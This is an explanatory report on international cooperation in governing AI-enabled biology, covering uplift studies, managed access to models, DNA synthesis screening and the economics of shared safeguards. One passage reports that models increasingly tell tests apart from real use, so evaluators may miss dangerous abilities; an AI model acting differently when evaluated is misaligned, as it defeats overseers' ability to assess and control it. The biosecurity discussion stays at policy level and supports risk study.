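# International cooperation on governing AI-enabled biology after the Paris AI Action Summit

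## What is AI-enabled biology, and what does governing it involve?

AI-enabled biology is the use of AI systems to understand, design or carry out work on living things and their molecules. Examples include a chatbot that helps a graduate student plan an experiment, a program that predicts the shape of a protein, and a robot that handles samples on a language model's instructions. Universities and drug companies use these systems to study disease and look for medicines. Some of the same abilities could help someone make a biological weapon, or could contribute to a laboratory accident.

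Governing AI-enabled biology means deciding who may use which tools, who tests them, and who is responsible for what happens in the laboratory. National governments make many of these decisions. AI companies, DNA suppliers, research funders and universities make others, often without a legal requirement to do so. International cooperation is meant to make these decisions consistent across countries, and its forms vary widely in how binding they are.

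### Two kinds of model

General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, handle many kinds of task. They write text and computer code, and in biology they can explain a paper, plan an experiment or work out why one failed. Biological models are narrower tools that developers train on biological data to predict or design molecules, or even whole genomes (a genome is an organism's complete genetic text). Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, for example, predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from the sequence of its building blocks. Its developers trained it on about 200,000 protein structures that laboratories had worked out by experiment and placed in a public database, according to the National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025).

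General-purpose AI models can help improve laboratory methods. In an experiment described in *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025), OpenAI and a biosecurity start-up, Red Queen Bio, asked GPT-5 to improve a routine method for copying a piece of DNA inside bacteria. GPT-5 proposed eight to ten variations at a time, and scientists tested them in the lab and gave the best results back to the model for another round. The final method produced 79 times as many correct copies as the original from the same amount of DNA. Most of that gain came from a simple change to the last step, which the model suggested in a single batch of proposals. Five rounds of proposals and tests on the earlier step improved that step about 2.6-fold. OpenAI cautioned that the improvements were specific to its set-up.

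Biological models have advanced furthest with bacteriophages, or phages, which are viruses that infect bacteria but not human cells. Researchers at Stanford University used two models, Evo 1 and Evo 2, to write phage genomes. The models learn patterns from millions of natural DNA sequences, much as a chatbot's model learns from text, as EMJ's *Researchers Create First AI Viruses to Target Bacteria* explains. The models generated thousands of designs, and the team made and tested nearly 300. Sixteen produced working phages, according to Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*. Doctors want such phages because they can kill one kind of bacterium and spare the useful ones in the gut. In *Scientists have deployed an AI-designed virus*, Rao (2026) reported in October that researchers at Radical Numerics, a California start-up, had given a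 patient an AI-designed phage to try to treat a deadly bacterial infection.

General-purpose and biological models are increasingly used together. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) describes a project in which the company gave Claude long written instructions and access to publicly available protein-design models. Claude chose which of these models to use and ran them. Anthropic's staff approved its requests and kept the computers going, but gave no scientific guidance once the work had begun. A rule that covered only general-purpose models, or only biological ones, would not cover everything the two can do together.

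### From an idea to a product

Anthropic's project also shows how biological engineering works from start to finish. It began with the idea of finding a small new protein that would bind to TNFα, one of the proteins Anthropic's staff picked as targets. The immune system releases TNFα to trigger inflammation, and some very successful drugs, including Humira, work by blocking it.

Next, in the design stage, Claude chose where on each target the new protein should attach, generated candidates, and discarded those that its software predicted would fail. Anthropic says this work has historically taken a specialist weeks or months per target. Claude's sessions lasted one or two days, though they could use thousands of hours of computing time on specialised chips. The design stage produces only a text file containing a string of letters that specifies a molecule.

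To make a designed protein, a researcher usually orders DNA that encodes it from a manufacturer, and living cells or cell extracts then build the protein from the DNA. Two outside firms, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, made the proteins Claude designed and tested whether they bound to their targets. Of 1,320 designs, 354 did, with at least one success for 14 of the 15 targets. In most projects, researchers use results like these in another round of design, a loop that the National Academies committee calls "Design-Build-Test-Learn".

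Developing a product takes considerably more work. Anthropic calls a tightly binding protein just the first step towards a drug-like molecule, and a medicine then needs animal studies, trials in people and a regulator's approval. Other products are used in factories. The University of Manchester's *Manchester helps validate AI protein design breakthrough* reports that the university's scientists tested AI-designed enzymes for a key step in making lenacapavir, an HIV drug.

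The National Academies committee judged in 2025 that, along this path, AI helped most with ideas and design and did not necessarily make physical production easier. Laboratory robots may change that. In OpenAI's project, a robot turned plain-English instructions into laboratory steps. Using one of GPT-5's methods, it achieved nearly as large a relative improvement as people had, but its absolute yield was about a tenth of theirs.

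Different people can intervene at each stage of a project. While the work is still on a computer, the AI model's developer has the most direct control, because it can block certain requests or limit who uses the model. Governments could also act at this stage, but the United States has mostly held back. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) notes that the White House's July 2026 policy on high-risk research does not prohibit purely computational work unless it involves an "entity of concern", such as a country of concern. When someone orders the DNA, the supplier can check the sequence and the customer, which is called synthesis screening. In the laboratory, the employer, the funder and government inspectors can ask what the work is for and halt it.

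A medicines regulator, the last of the usual checks, protects patients but would do little against misuse, because someone who meant harm would not apply for a licence. That person might also have no funder or university safety committee. This is one reason so much of the debate is about access to models and orders for DNA. A biological threat becomes real only when someone physically makes the agent, as the National Academies committee pointed out, whereas a fake video can do damage as soon as software produces it.

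### The language of risk and access

Something is dual-use if it has both beneficial and harmful uses. A fermentation tank that grows yeast for a bakery could also grow harmful microbes. *Responsible AI in biotechnology* (2025) points out that weapons work uses many of the same materials and technologies as medicine, public health and agriculture, so outsiders have trouble telling them apart. Software poses the same difficulty. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) gives the example of a model that predicts how easily a new virus will spread. Vaccine developers would want that prediction, and so might someone who intends harm.

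Biosecurity measures, such as a lock on the sample freezer, guard against deliberate misuse, theft or release, while biosafety measures, such as gloves, guard against accidents. One event can involve both biosecurity and biosafety, and a laboratory can be good at one and poor at the other.

Uplift is how much better a person does a harmful task with an AI system than with the other resources available. Researchers can study it safely by using harmless tasks instead. For example, one group of students could plan a yeast experiment with a search engine, while a second group uses the search engine and a chatbot. The difference between their scores is the uplift. The comparison group matters because a chatbot that only repeats what a textbook says may look impressive and still add nothing. Chan and colleagues suggest that someone with university training in biology may gain more than a complete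 novice, because that person can ask better questions and judge the answers.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. The weights are the numbers a model acquires in training, and together with the code they make up the working model. EvolutionaryScale, for example, released a small version of its protein model ESM3 for academic research and kept the larger one behind an online service. Open release lets a scientist with a modest budget adapt a model to a new crop or a neglected disease without asking permission. But Carter and Butchello observe that users can also remove built-in safeguards, and that a developer who changes its mind cannot recall the copies. Withholding the weights may not be enough to control access to a model's capabilities if the code and training data are public, since a skilled group with enough computing power could train an equivalent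 model.

Managed access means giving a powerful tool only to users who have been checked. Biologists were familiar with the practice well before the current AI models. GISAID, a database of influenza genomes, asks users to register with an institutional email address and accept its terms. Google DeepMind lets anyone use a version of AlphaFold 3 online, but only users with an academic or other non-commercial affiliation can download the weights. OpenAI has stricter checks for GPT-Rosalind, its model for life-sciences research. Access began in April 2026 with selected customers such as Moderna and the Allen Institute. The conditions include legitimate research and strong security controls, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026). In September the company opened the programme to eligible organisations worldwide, according to its *Introducing new capabilities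 to GPT‑Rosalind* (2026).

Fairness is the hard part of managed access, because a large drug company can prove who it is far more easily than a small laboratory in a poor country. Carter and Butchello therefore want criteria that any researcher with a legitimate purpose could meet, "even under diverse circumstances". They also propose matching the checks to each model's risk, so that the many biological models with little potential for misuse stay open to all.

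### Four kinds of international arrangement

A political declaration is a text in which governments state shared aims, for instance that developers should test powerful models before releasing them. Other governments, journalists and voters can hold a signatory to its words, but no court can enforce them, and a new government can drop the declaration without breaking any law. Because declarations are not legally binding, they seldom need a vote in parliament and rivals give up little by signing, so governments can agree on them quickly. Companies sometimes sign similar pledges, with similar force.

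Technical standards set out how to do a task, such as how to record the results of a model test so that a laboratory abroad can repeat it. Governments, industry groups and bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization write them. Standards are voluntary unless a law, a contract or a funder requires people to follow them. The White House imposed such a requirement in November 2026, when it told recipients of federal life-sciences money to buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers. A foreign supplier with no American customers could ignore that rule.

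In shared testing, government bodies, usually AI safety institutes, examine the same model or compare methods. The institutes' obligations to each other depend on what they have agreed, which may be only to exchange results. A developer that has signed an agreement with an institute must give it the access the agreement specifies. Without such an agreement or a national law, the institutes cannot force a company to hand over a model or delay a release because of what they find. Their tests provide evidence, but someone with more authority has to act on it.

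A binding treaty creates duties under international law for the states that join it. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), a treaty in force since 1975, bans biological weapons. Treaties usually affect companies and universities only through the national laws that each member state passes. A state that never joined has no duties under the treaty, and members can often withdraw. A treaty can also forbid something without giving anyone the right to inspect.

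The four do different jobs, so more treaties would not be enough, and ranking the four by legal force would be a mistake. A treaty can ban a weapon, but DNA suppliers need a technical standard to decide which orders to check more closely, and testing is needed to find out whether a new model changes the risks. Treaties are also slow to update, because amending one requires the consent of many governments. In 2025 the National Academies committee found that no available AI tool could design a virus from scratch. Stanford's phages made that finding out of date within the year, at least for viruses that infect bacteria and for designs modelled on a natural virus. A treaty that listed particular tools or abilities would have become outdated just as fast. The committee proposed an "if-then" approach, in which the appearance of a certain kind of data prompts a search for the abilities it could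 make possible. Testers and standards bodies can work that way more easily than treaty negotiators can.

### The AI summits

Much of the recent diplomacy on advanced AI has run through four summits:

- November 2023: AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park, United Kingdom
- May 2024: AI Seoul Summit, South Korea
- February 2025: AI Action Summit, Paris, France
- February 2026: AI Impact Summit, New Delhi, India

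## How much does AI add to biological risk today?

Worries about AI and biology usually rest on one of two claims. The first is that AI lets more people attempt serious harm, because a model can supply knowledge that untrained people lack. The second is that AI increases the worst harm experts could cause, for instance by helping them design a pathogen (a disease-causing microbe) more dangerous than any in nature. These claims need different evidence, because a trial with students cannot measure what a model would add to a government weapons programme, and a phage designed at Stanford does not show that a beginner could make a virus.

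How much AI helps also depends on who uses it. Chan and colleagues argue that people acting alone mainly gain information and help with troubleshooting, and still struggle with the practical work. States already employ experts, so AI would improve their abilities proportionally less. Even so, a modest gain could matter a great deal to a group that has specialists, private data and automated laboratories.

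### The International AI Safety Report

Governments at the Bletchley summit asked for a shared scientific assessment of advanced AI, which became the *International AI Safety Report*. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs it, and a team of more than 30 writes it. Staff at the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, act as its secretariat. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated experts to comment on the latest draft. The countries listed include China but not the United States.

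Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the second edition in February and had full discretion over its content. They make no policy recommendations, and the report does not commit any government to its findings. Any influence it has comes from its writers' reputation and the range of governments that took part.

The findings on biology became more worrying between the two editions. In January 2025, Bengio's team reported that a general-purpose model had sometimes beaten experts with internet access at planning how to produce biological weapons. One company had raised its rating of its best model's biological risk from "low" to "medium". The team added that a real attempt would still require substantial resources and expertise. A year later, several companies had put extra safeguards on new models because they could not rule out through testing that the models would meaningfully help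 novices develop such weapons.

"Could not rule out" is a weak finding, since a company can reach it without seeing anyone succeed. In its September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic went further and concluded that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It therefore limits Mythos 5.1 to vetted users and gives everyone else a version with stricter safeguards.

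### Tests on a computer

The easiest way to measure a model's knowledge of biology is to give it an exam. The Virology Capabilities Test, for example, covers laboratory experiments that have gone wrong. Virologists answering questions in their own specialities scored 22.1%, while the best model, OpenAI's o3, scored 43.8%. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, noted that o3 outperformed 94% of the experts.

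Models have since become too good for many of these exams. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, found that many of the tasks no longer provide useful information. Some hard tasks still do, and recent models have improved most on difficult tasks that may be relevant to real-world risk. Bengio and colleagues also warn that testers could miss a dangerous ability because models now more often distinguish a test from real use.

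An exam also tests the model alone, but uplift depends on what a person can do with it. Early studies found little uplift. OpenAI tested 100 people in 2024 and found that GPT-4 gave at most a mild benefit over the internet alone, too small to distinguish from chance. RAND, a policy research institute, found no significant difference between attack plans teams wrote with and without a model. In December 2024, Peppin, Reuel, Casper and colleagues reviewed the research in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* and judged much of it immature or speculative. They concluded that the models of the time posed no immediate risk, which was reasonable given the evidence they had.

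A study of newer models had a different result. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve on a computer. Ten, with backgrounds such as English and philosophy, alternated between using AI and using only the internet. The other 47 could program, and each typically did one long task, either with AI or with only the internet. The AI users could choose among several models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, later in the study, Claude Opus 4. Participants had up to 13 hours for some tasks.

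AI raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. The study's headline figure, that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), is a ratio of odds, so it is larger than the ratio of those percentages. On the virology exam, novices scored 28% with AI and 5% without it, while experts scored 22%.

In a study by Zhang and colleagues, novices with AI beat experts on three of the four tests that had an expert comparison. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could not use AI. Most of the AI-assisted answers were still wrong, and the models often did better on their own than when a novice was using them. In one long virology task, where everyone received the key scientific paper at the start, AI made no clear difference. The team suspects that AI usually helped partly by finding the right literature.

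In one study, 89.6% of participants with access to AI gave no indication of difficulty with the models' safeguards. In July 2026, researchers at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory reported in *An Early Warning of Emerging Biosecurity Risks in Frontier LLMs* that 14 leading American and Chinese models had widespread weaknesses in their biological safeguards, and that a model could produce worrying biological designs.

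The Shanghai study is a warning about safeguards and does not measure uplift. The evidence that the designs would be harmful comes largely from software predictions. It is also unclear what the team physically made. According to the abstract, tests showed that selected designs could be produced in the laboratory, but according to the introduction, for safety reasons the team did not synthesize them.

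### The Active Site trial

Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, tested whether AI's help with computer-based tasks carries over to laboratory work. Its study, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to use either AI models and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76). Earlier studies of this kind had ten participants or fewer.

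The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory, with safety training but no instruction in the methods. Their five tasks modelled the steps for producing a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus that does not cause disease as a stand-in. The staff who assessed their samples did not know which participants had used AI.

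The AI group could use the leading models of the time: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 series, and several OpenAI models including o3 and GPT-4.5. The group gained access to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 in August, more than halfway through the trial. The trial measured what the models could contribute with the companies' filters for dangerous requests turned off.

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, a difference that could easily be due to chance. AI seemed to help more with growing human cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. The AI group also succeeded at this task about six days sooner on average. It got further through the work too, with a higher completion rate than the internet group on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. When Hong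 and colleagues combined the tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

This result does not rule out that AI helps novices. The researchers had planned for 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish the core tasks, but so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. On the other hand, a real attacker would also have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory and join the tasks into one project, which the participants did not have to do.

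The models are also out of date. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the AI group's notebooks and chat records with colleagues at RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. They focused on a step that people do on a computer, choosing which pieces of DNA to join. In the original analysis, 56 people had asked for the right materials but only 12 succeeded, so practical skill looked like the main obstacle. The notebooks provide evidence against this, because only 29 people had used both the right pieces and a suitable method in their last attempt. Among those 29, the success rate for the hands-on work was 41%, compared with 21% in the original analysis.

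Bad advice from the models was therefore part of the problem. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes and handle poorly written questions better, and they think a new trial could find more uplift. That is reasonable, but novices may still follow better advice incorrectly, and only another trial with people can show how much difference it makes.

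### Practical skill as a barrier

The argument about novices is often about tacit knowledge, skill that is hard to learn from written instructions. An experienced biologist, for example, may notice that cells look unhealthy long before a beginner does. Many sceptics think this barrier will remain even if models can supply everything in the textbooks. The trial gives them some support. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, and people who used AI more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026), an article in MIT Technology Review's Japanese edition, reports that quite a few scientists consider existing protections sufficient.

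In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock, Mak and their colleagues at SecureBio (2026) reply that “tacit knowledge” lumps together very different skills. A beginner can learn to measure small volumes of liquid within weeks, but learning to diagnose an unfamiliar failure takes years. They argue that the simplest route to misuse requires only the basic skills, which many people already have. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and about 7,500 students a year enter iGEM, an international competition in which teams engineer living things.

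The trial fits parts of both arguments. Growing cells was supposed to be hard for the reasons sceptics give, yet more than half the people without AI managed it. Very few completed the later tasks. iGEM teams are also an imperfect guide to what an isolated attacker could do, because they usually have mentors and access to a laboratory. SecureBio's staff contributed to both Zhang and colleagues' study and the reanalysis of the trial, so much of the case for greater uplift comes from one organisation. Replication by an unconnected group would be valuable, though the overlap is no reason to dismiss the case.

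Developers are trying to make their tests more like real laboratory work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (November 2026) introduced 100 tasks in which AI agents interpret raw results from routine experiments. Many older tests use clean charts from published papers, whereas working scientists deal with failed experiments and ambiguous images. OpenAI also commissioned a simulation in which GPT-6.2 Astra had to plan and run several weeks of work on three harmless organisms. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes the company's admission that it has no threshold yet for a concerning result in that test. The simulation also assumed an advanced, well-resourced facility, which few novices would have.

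Even a large uplift in laboratory success would not increase outbreaks by the same proportion, because an attacker also needs a motive, materials and a way to avoid detection. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters judged that a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a future version of the Active Site trial found that AI made novices five times as successful. This is an informed guess and should be treated with caution, because the forecasters had expected 27% of the AI group to finish the core tasks in the original trial, about five times the actual figure.

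### What AI could add for experts

There is much less direct evidence that AI increases the worst harm experts could cause. The most informative experiment would be to ask a skilled team to build something more dangerous than anything in nature. Nobody should run that experiment, so researchers have to rely on harmless substitutes and on tests that stop at the planning stage.

The Stanford phages of 2025 are the strongest physical evidence so far, because earlier successes mostly involved single proteins or small groups of genes, not whole genomes. The team based its designs on ΦX174, a small, well-known phage. The 16 working phages differed substantially from known sequences, but a later analysis that Chan and colleagues cite found that the model's successes stayed close to what evolution had already produced.

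The phages are a long way from a new human disease. A dangerous virus would have to multiply in people, spread between them and make them ill, and a new sequence does not necessarily have those traits. Chan and colleagues found no published study in which AI designed a new human pathogen that then worked in the laboratory. The phages make the claim about worst-case harm more credible than it was in 2024, but they do not show that anyone can now do what it describes. Much of the remaining uncertainty concerns biological models, which the Global Risk Index rates by their potential for misuse.

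General-purpose models could also help experts with planning. Anthropic tested this for Claude Mythos Preview, its restricted model from April 2026, in a study with 33 PhD-level biologists. Participants with AI scored an average of 0.64 out of 1 for their plans, compared with 0.37 for those with only the internet. The assessors did not consider even the best plans fully workable, and the study covered only plans on paper.

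Inventing something new appears to be harder for the models. Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that Claude Mythos 5.1 could not replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of novel weapons. OpenAI reached a similar view of GPT-6.2 Astra after asking two leading pandemic scientists to try a version without the usual safeguards. According to the passage that Turner quotes, the scientists found that the model "struggles to combine known biological concepts" into new threats.

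That test was narrow. OpenAI told the scientists to use short, open-ended requests, as someone without specialist knowledge might when first looking for an idea. The model could do better with an expert who already had a promising idea and spent months developing it. Two testers are also very few for such an important judgement, even if secrecy makes it difficult to involve many more. Government institutes run their own tests, which provide some check on the companies' conclusions.

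### Reported misuse

Records of what people have tried to do with AI are another kind of evidence. In September 2026 Anthropic published a threat intelligence report with five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could have supported the development of biological weapons. CBS News (2026), in *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*, reported that the company had blocked the users. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, stressed that no law required Anthropic to do so. Google has reported one case.

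The users in the Anthropic cases were scientists, whereas much of the research on uplift concerns complete novices. The cases show that a developer can sometimes spot and stop worrying work on its own service, but it can't see how an open-weight model is used on someone else's computer.

But five cases cannot show how common misuse is. The company decides what to look for and what to publish, and a rise in reported cases could just mean it has become better at finding them. Because so much biology is dual-use, a chat record may leave the user's intention unclear. It also cannot show whether the user would have succeeded, or could have found the same information in a library. Answering those questions would take an investigation outside the company, with access to the person's laboratory, orders and colleagues.

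### Accidents

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, argues that accidents deserve as much attention as attacks. There is a good case for this, because far more people do biology for legitimate reasons than want to cause harm, and AI may encourage some legitimate practitioners to attempt work beyond their training. Zhang and colleagues likewise warn about well-intentioned people who are not careful enough.

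The Active Site trial suggests one way AI could make laboratory accidents more likely. The models frequently recommended the wrong DNA sequences and materials, and the novices often could not tell that the advice was wrong. In that laboratory, with a harmless virus and compulsory safety training, the usual result was a failed experiment. Trusting wrong advice could do more damage in a laboratory that handles dangerous microbes. AI could also make some laboratories safer, for instance by catching a mistake in a plan before anyone starts work, so its overall effect on accidents is hard to predict.

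Many measures against misuse would do little to prevent accidents. A managed access programme would admit a qualified scientist with a legitimate project, and a DNA supplier would have no reason to suspect the scientist's order. Training, supervision and suitable equipment matter more, and the laboratory and its regulator are responsible for them. Uplift trials provide little information about the risk of accidents because they measure whether people complete a task, not how safely they do it. Researchers could start to measure safety by recording spills, contamination and near misses in the same trials.

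## Why can no country contain the risk alone?

A government can license and inspect the laboratories on its territory, but an outbreak that began in another country could still reach its people. AI models and made-to-order DNA cross borders too. Many national measures are still useful, and the case for cooperation is much stronger for some than for others.

### How the risk crosses borders

Infection is the most familiar way for the risk to cross borders. COVID-19 spread from a cluster in Wuhan, helped by air travel, and by December 2022 the world had about 652 million cases, according to *COVID-19 Activities* (2023), an economic analysis of the pandemic response. In *Mitigating Risks from Gene Editing and Synthetic Biology*, Patrick and Barton (2024) describe an "epidemiologically interdependent world" in which a dangerous pathogen can do great harm whether it arises naturally, escapes from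 a laboratory or is deliberately designed.

Infection that crosses borders weakens laboratory licensing more than any other measure, because licensing can only prevent outbreaks that would start at home. The people living near the laboratory gain the most from that protection. Disease surveillance, hospitals and vaccines help a country wherever an outbreak starts. Masks and social distancing mainly benefit the places that use them, so a country has good reason to prepare for them whatever its neighbours do.

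Model weights are hard to contain because anyone who downloads an open-weight model can copy it to a computer in another country. The developer cannot monitor or recall those copies, so a national law requiring developers to watch for dangerous requests would do little about a model that a foreign company has released openly.

Withholding a model delays others' access to similar abilities, but estimates of the delay vary. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking, and warned against drawing conclusions about other abilities. For general ability, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a gap of four to eight months, while Bengio and colleagues put it at about a year. In biology, the gap has at times been very small. When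 OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it scored 1.2 percentage points below the company's leading closed model on a test of practical laboratory knowledge, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026).

Open-weight models also tend to be less cautious. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* covers 52 models from 10 developers, and no open-weight model came close to the most cautious models at refusing dangerous biology questions. But copying weights does not weaken measures that apply to physical work, such as synthesis screening and laboratory inspection.

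When people use a model that stays on its developer's computers, the developer's home government has far more power than the user's government. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving foreigners access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, according to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, and that Anthropic disabled both models for everyone. Fortune also reported that Anthropic restored worldwide access to Fable 5 at the end of the month, after the government relaxed the controls.

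A government can set conditions for selling a foreign model in its country, but it cannot easily see how people elsewhere use it. Some biological models raise the same difficulty. An interviewee told NTI (2026), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, that a growing number of companies offer biological design services online. These companies keep their models' weights private.

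DNA suppliers and contract laboratories, which run experiments for paying customers, also sell internationally. A national screening law can bind suppliers in that country and restrict whom researchers there buy from. It has little effect on sales between foreign suppliers and foreign customers, and screening rules vary between countries. Contract laboratories have few standards of any kind for screening the work that customers send, according to Goldsmith's *Establishing US-China cooperation on open-source AI-biosecurity risks*. Licensing still works for these laboratories, because the country where an experiment takes place can inspect the laboratory.

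A developer could also respond to strict rules by moving abroad. Its former government could then no longer inspect its offices and computers, but could still decide whether the company may sell its models in the country it left.

CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, points out that open models come overwhelmingly from American and Chinese laboratories. The United States and China could therefore reduce much of the risk with domestic rules, if both chose to. A country with no large developer has far less influence over which models exist, and has to rely more on its laboratories, hospitals and DNA buyers.

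### Who pays for a shared safeguard

In an example with invented figures, a safeguard costs one country $1 billion and cuts expected worldwide losses by $5 billion. Expected losses are the damage a disaster would do multiplied by its probability. The country would bear 5% of those losses, so its own expected losses fall by $0.25 billion and it ends up $0.75 billion worse off. It has no self-interested reason to pay, though the world gains $4 billion net.

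The country would break even only if it bore 20% of the losses. A very large economy might bear that much, so it might sometimes pay for protection that everyone enjoys. Smaller countries would have to share the cost. If a group including the original country bore 60% of the losses and split the $1 billion in proportion to what each member gains, that country would pay about $83 million for a benefit of $250 million.

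The country would do better still by staying out. The rest of the group would gain $2.75 billion from spending $1 billion and would probably go ahead, so the country would get its $250 million without paying. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences describes the same temptation with clean air and water, which benefit every state even though each would prefer to leave the cost to others. If enough countries reason this way, nobody will build the safeguard.

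*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) argued that AI safety may be underfunded for this reason, and proposed a joint research project with contributions from many countries. Cooperation should be easiest where a country gives up little by sharing. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) applies this argument to certain methods of evaluating risk, and compares them to the safety information that Boeing and Airbus share even though they compete.

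Real decisions are harder than the example because nobody knows the figures. A finance minister can see the $1 billion in the budget, but the $5 billion depends on guesses about a rare event.

### When the weakest participant sets the level

Some kinds of protection depend on the total of what countries contribute. If ten countries stockpile protective equipment for common use, one that contributes nothing makes the stockpile smaller but does not undo the others' contributions. With other kinds, the weakest participant determines how well everyone is protected. A review of Scott Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?* gives the example of eradicating polio, which requires every country's effort. According to *COVID-19 Activities*, polio had still not been eradicated by 2023, when neither Afghanistan nor Pakistan had enough immune people to stop it from spreading.

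The incentives also differ. A country can hope to benefit from other countries' spending when contributions add up, but when the weakest participant sets the level of protection, a country that does nothing gets no benefit, so it has good reason to do its part if it can afford to. Richer countries can pay for those that can't, but each may wait for another to do it, and *COVID-19 Activities* finds that the prospects for such help get worse as more countries are able to provide it.

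AI-enabled biology has elements of both. For laboratory accidents, each laboratory's safety efforts mostly add to the total reduction in risk. If ten similar laboratories each have the same small chance of a serious leak, making nine of them safe prevents nine-tenths of the expected leaks, even if the last one does nothing.

Deliberate misuse is closer to the polio case, because a person who means harm can choose where to go. If nine out of ten DNA suppliers check their orders, that person can try the tenth, which therefore matters out of proportion to its market share. Partial screening is still useful because suppliers that receive a suspicious order may alert the authorities, but getting the last few suppliers to screen is worth a great deal of diplomatic effort.

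The release of open-weight models is the closest to a pure weakest-participant problem. If every developer but one withholds a dangerous model and the last publishes one just as capable, the others have only delayed access to that capability. But few developers can build such a model, so an agreement would need far fewer members than polio eradication does, though they would have to include companies in the United States and China, whose governments mistrust each other.

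The group is also likely to grow. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites estimates that the cost of matching GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, fell from $4.6 million in 2020 to $450,000 in 2022.

With vaccines and methods for testing models, by contrast, one country's success can serve everyone, as long as that country shares the result and others can afford to use it.

### Do strict rules push work abroad?

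Opponents of strict national rules argue that dangerous work will continue elsewhere, and that the country with the rules will fall behind. OpenAI has warned that "regulatory arbitrage", or moving to wherever the rules are loosest, will drive AI development to places with little oversight. American politicians more often talk about China, as in Digital Journal's *US House Speaker warns curbing AI too sharply could leave China ahead* (2026).

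Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, replies that countries would gain little by giving up their rules. On a website where users compare models' answers, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. A country that gave up safety rules to move faster might gain only a few months. China also has binding rules, which reportedly delayed Baidu's chatbot by about six months.

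Both points can also support the other side. If rivals are only months apart, a company could lose its lead through a six-month delay, and Baidu's experience is evidence that rules can cause one that long. Abiri answers that well-designed rules cause less delay. Most leading Chinese models later passed their checks within weeks, once the paperwork was standard. In the United States, the median review time for new drugs fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 after Congress reformed the process. Abiri accepts that badly designed rules can do real harm. The article makes a good case that safety rules are not always ruinous, but much of its evidence comes from finance, medicine and environmental law, and it does not establish how burdensome a particular rule on AI and biology would be.

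The European Investment Bank's *Drivers of relocation by innovative EU startups and scaleups* (2026) provides some direct evidence about companies that move. It draws on interviews with 71 companies, most of them European start-ups that had relocated. Fifty-five had gone to the United States. Access to markets and funding was the main reason for moving, and regulation was one of several others. All 71 had moved only in part and kept their research and development in the EU. The sample was not representative, and the study was not about AI safety rules.

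Companies also talk about relocating more often than they do it. ITPro's *Startup founders lament 'regulatory friction' despite EU simplification efforts* reports a survey in which 24% of respondents had moved their headquarters because of regulation or were considering it. European Commission researchers put the relocation rate for start-ups with venture capital at 3.3% to 4.3%. Heise's *Bird leaves EU* reports that Bird, a Dutch software company, announced it was leaving Europe for a better environment for AI but planned to keep a European office and continue paying Dutch taxes. None of these cases involves a leading AI developer moving its research to escape a safety rule.

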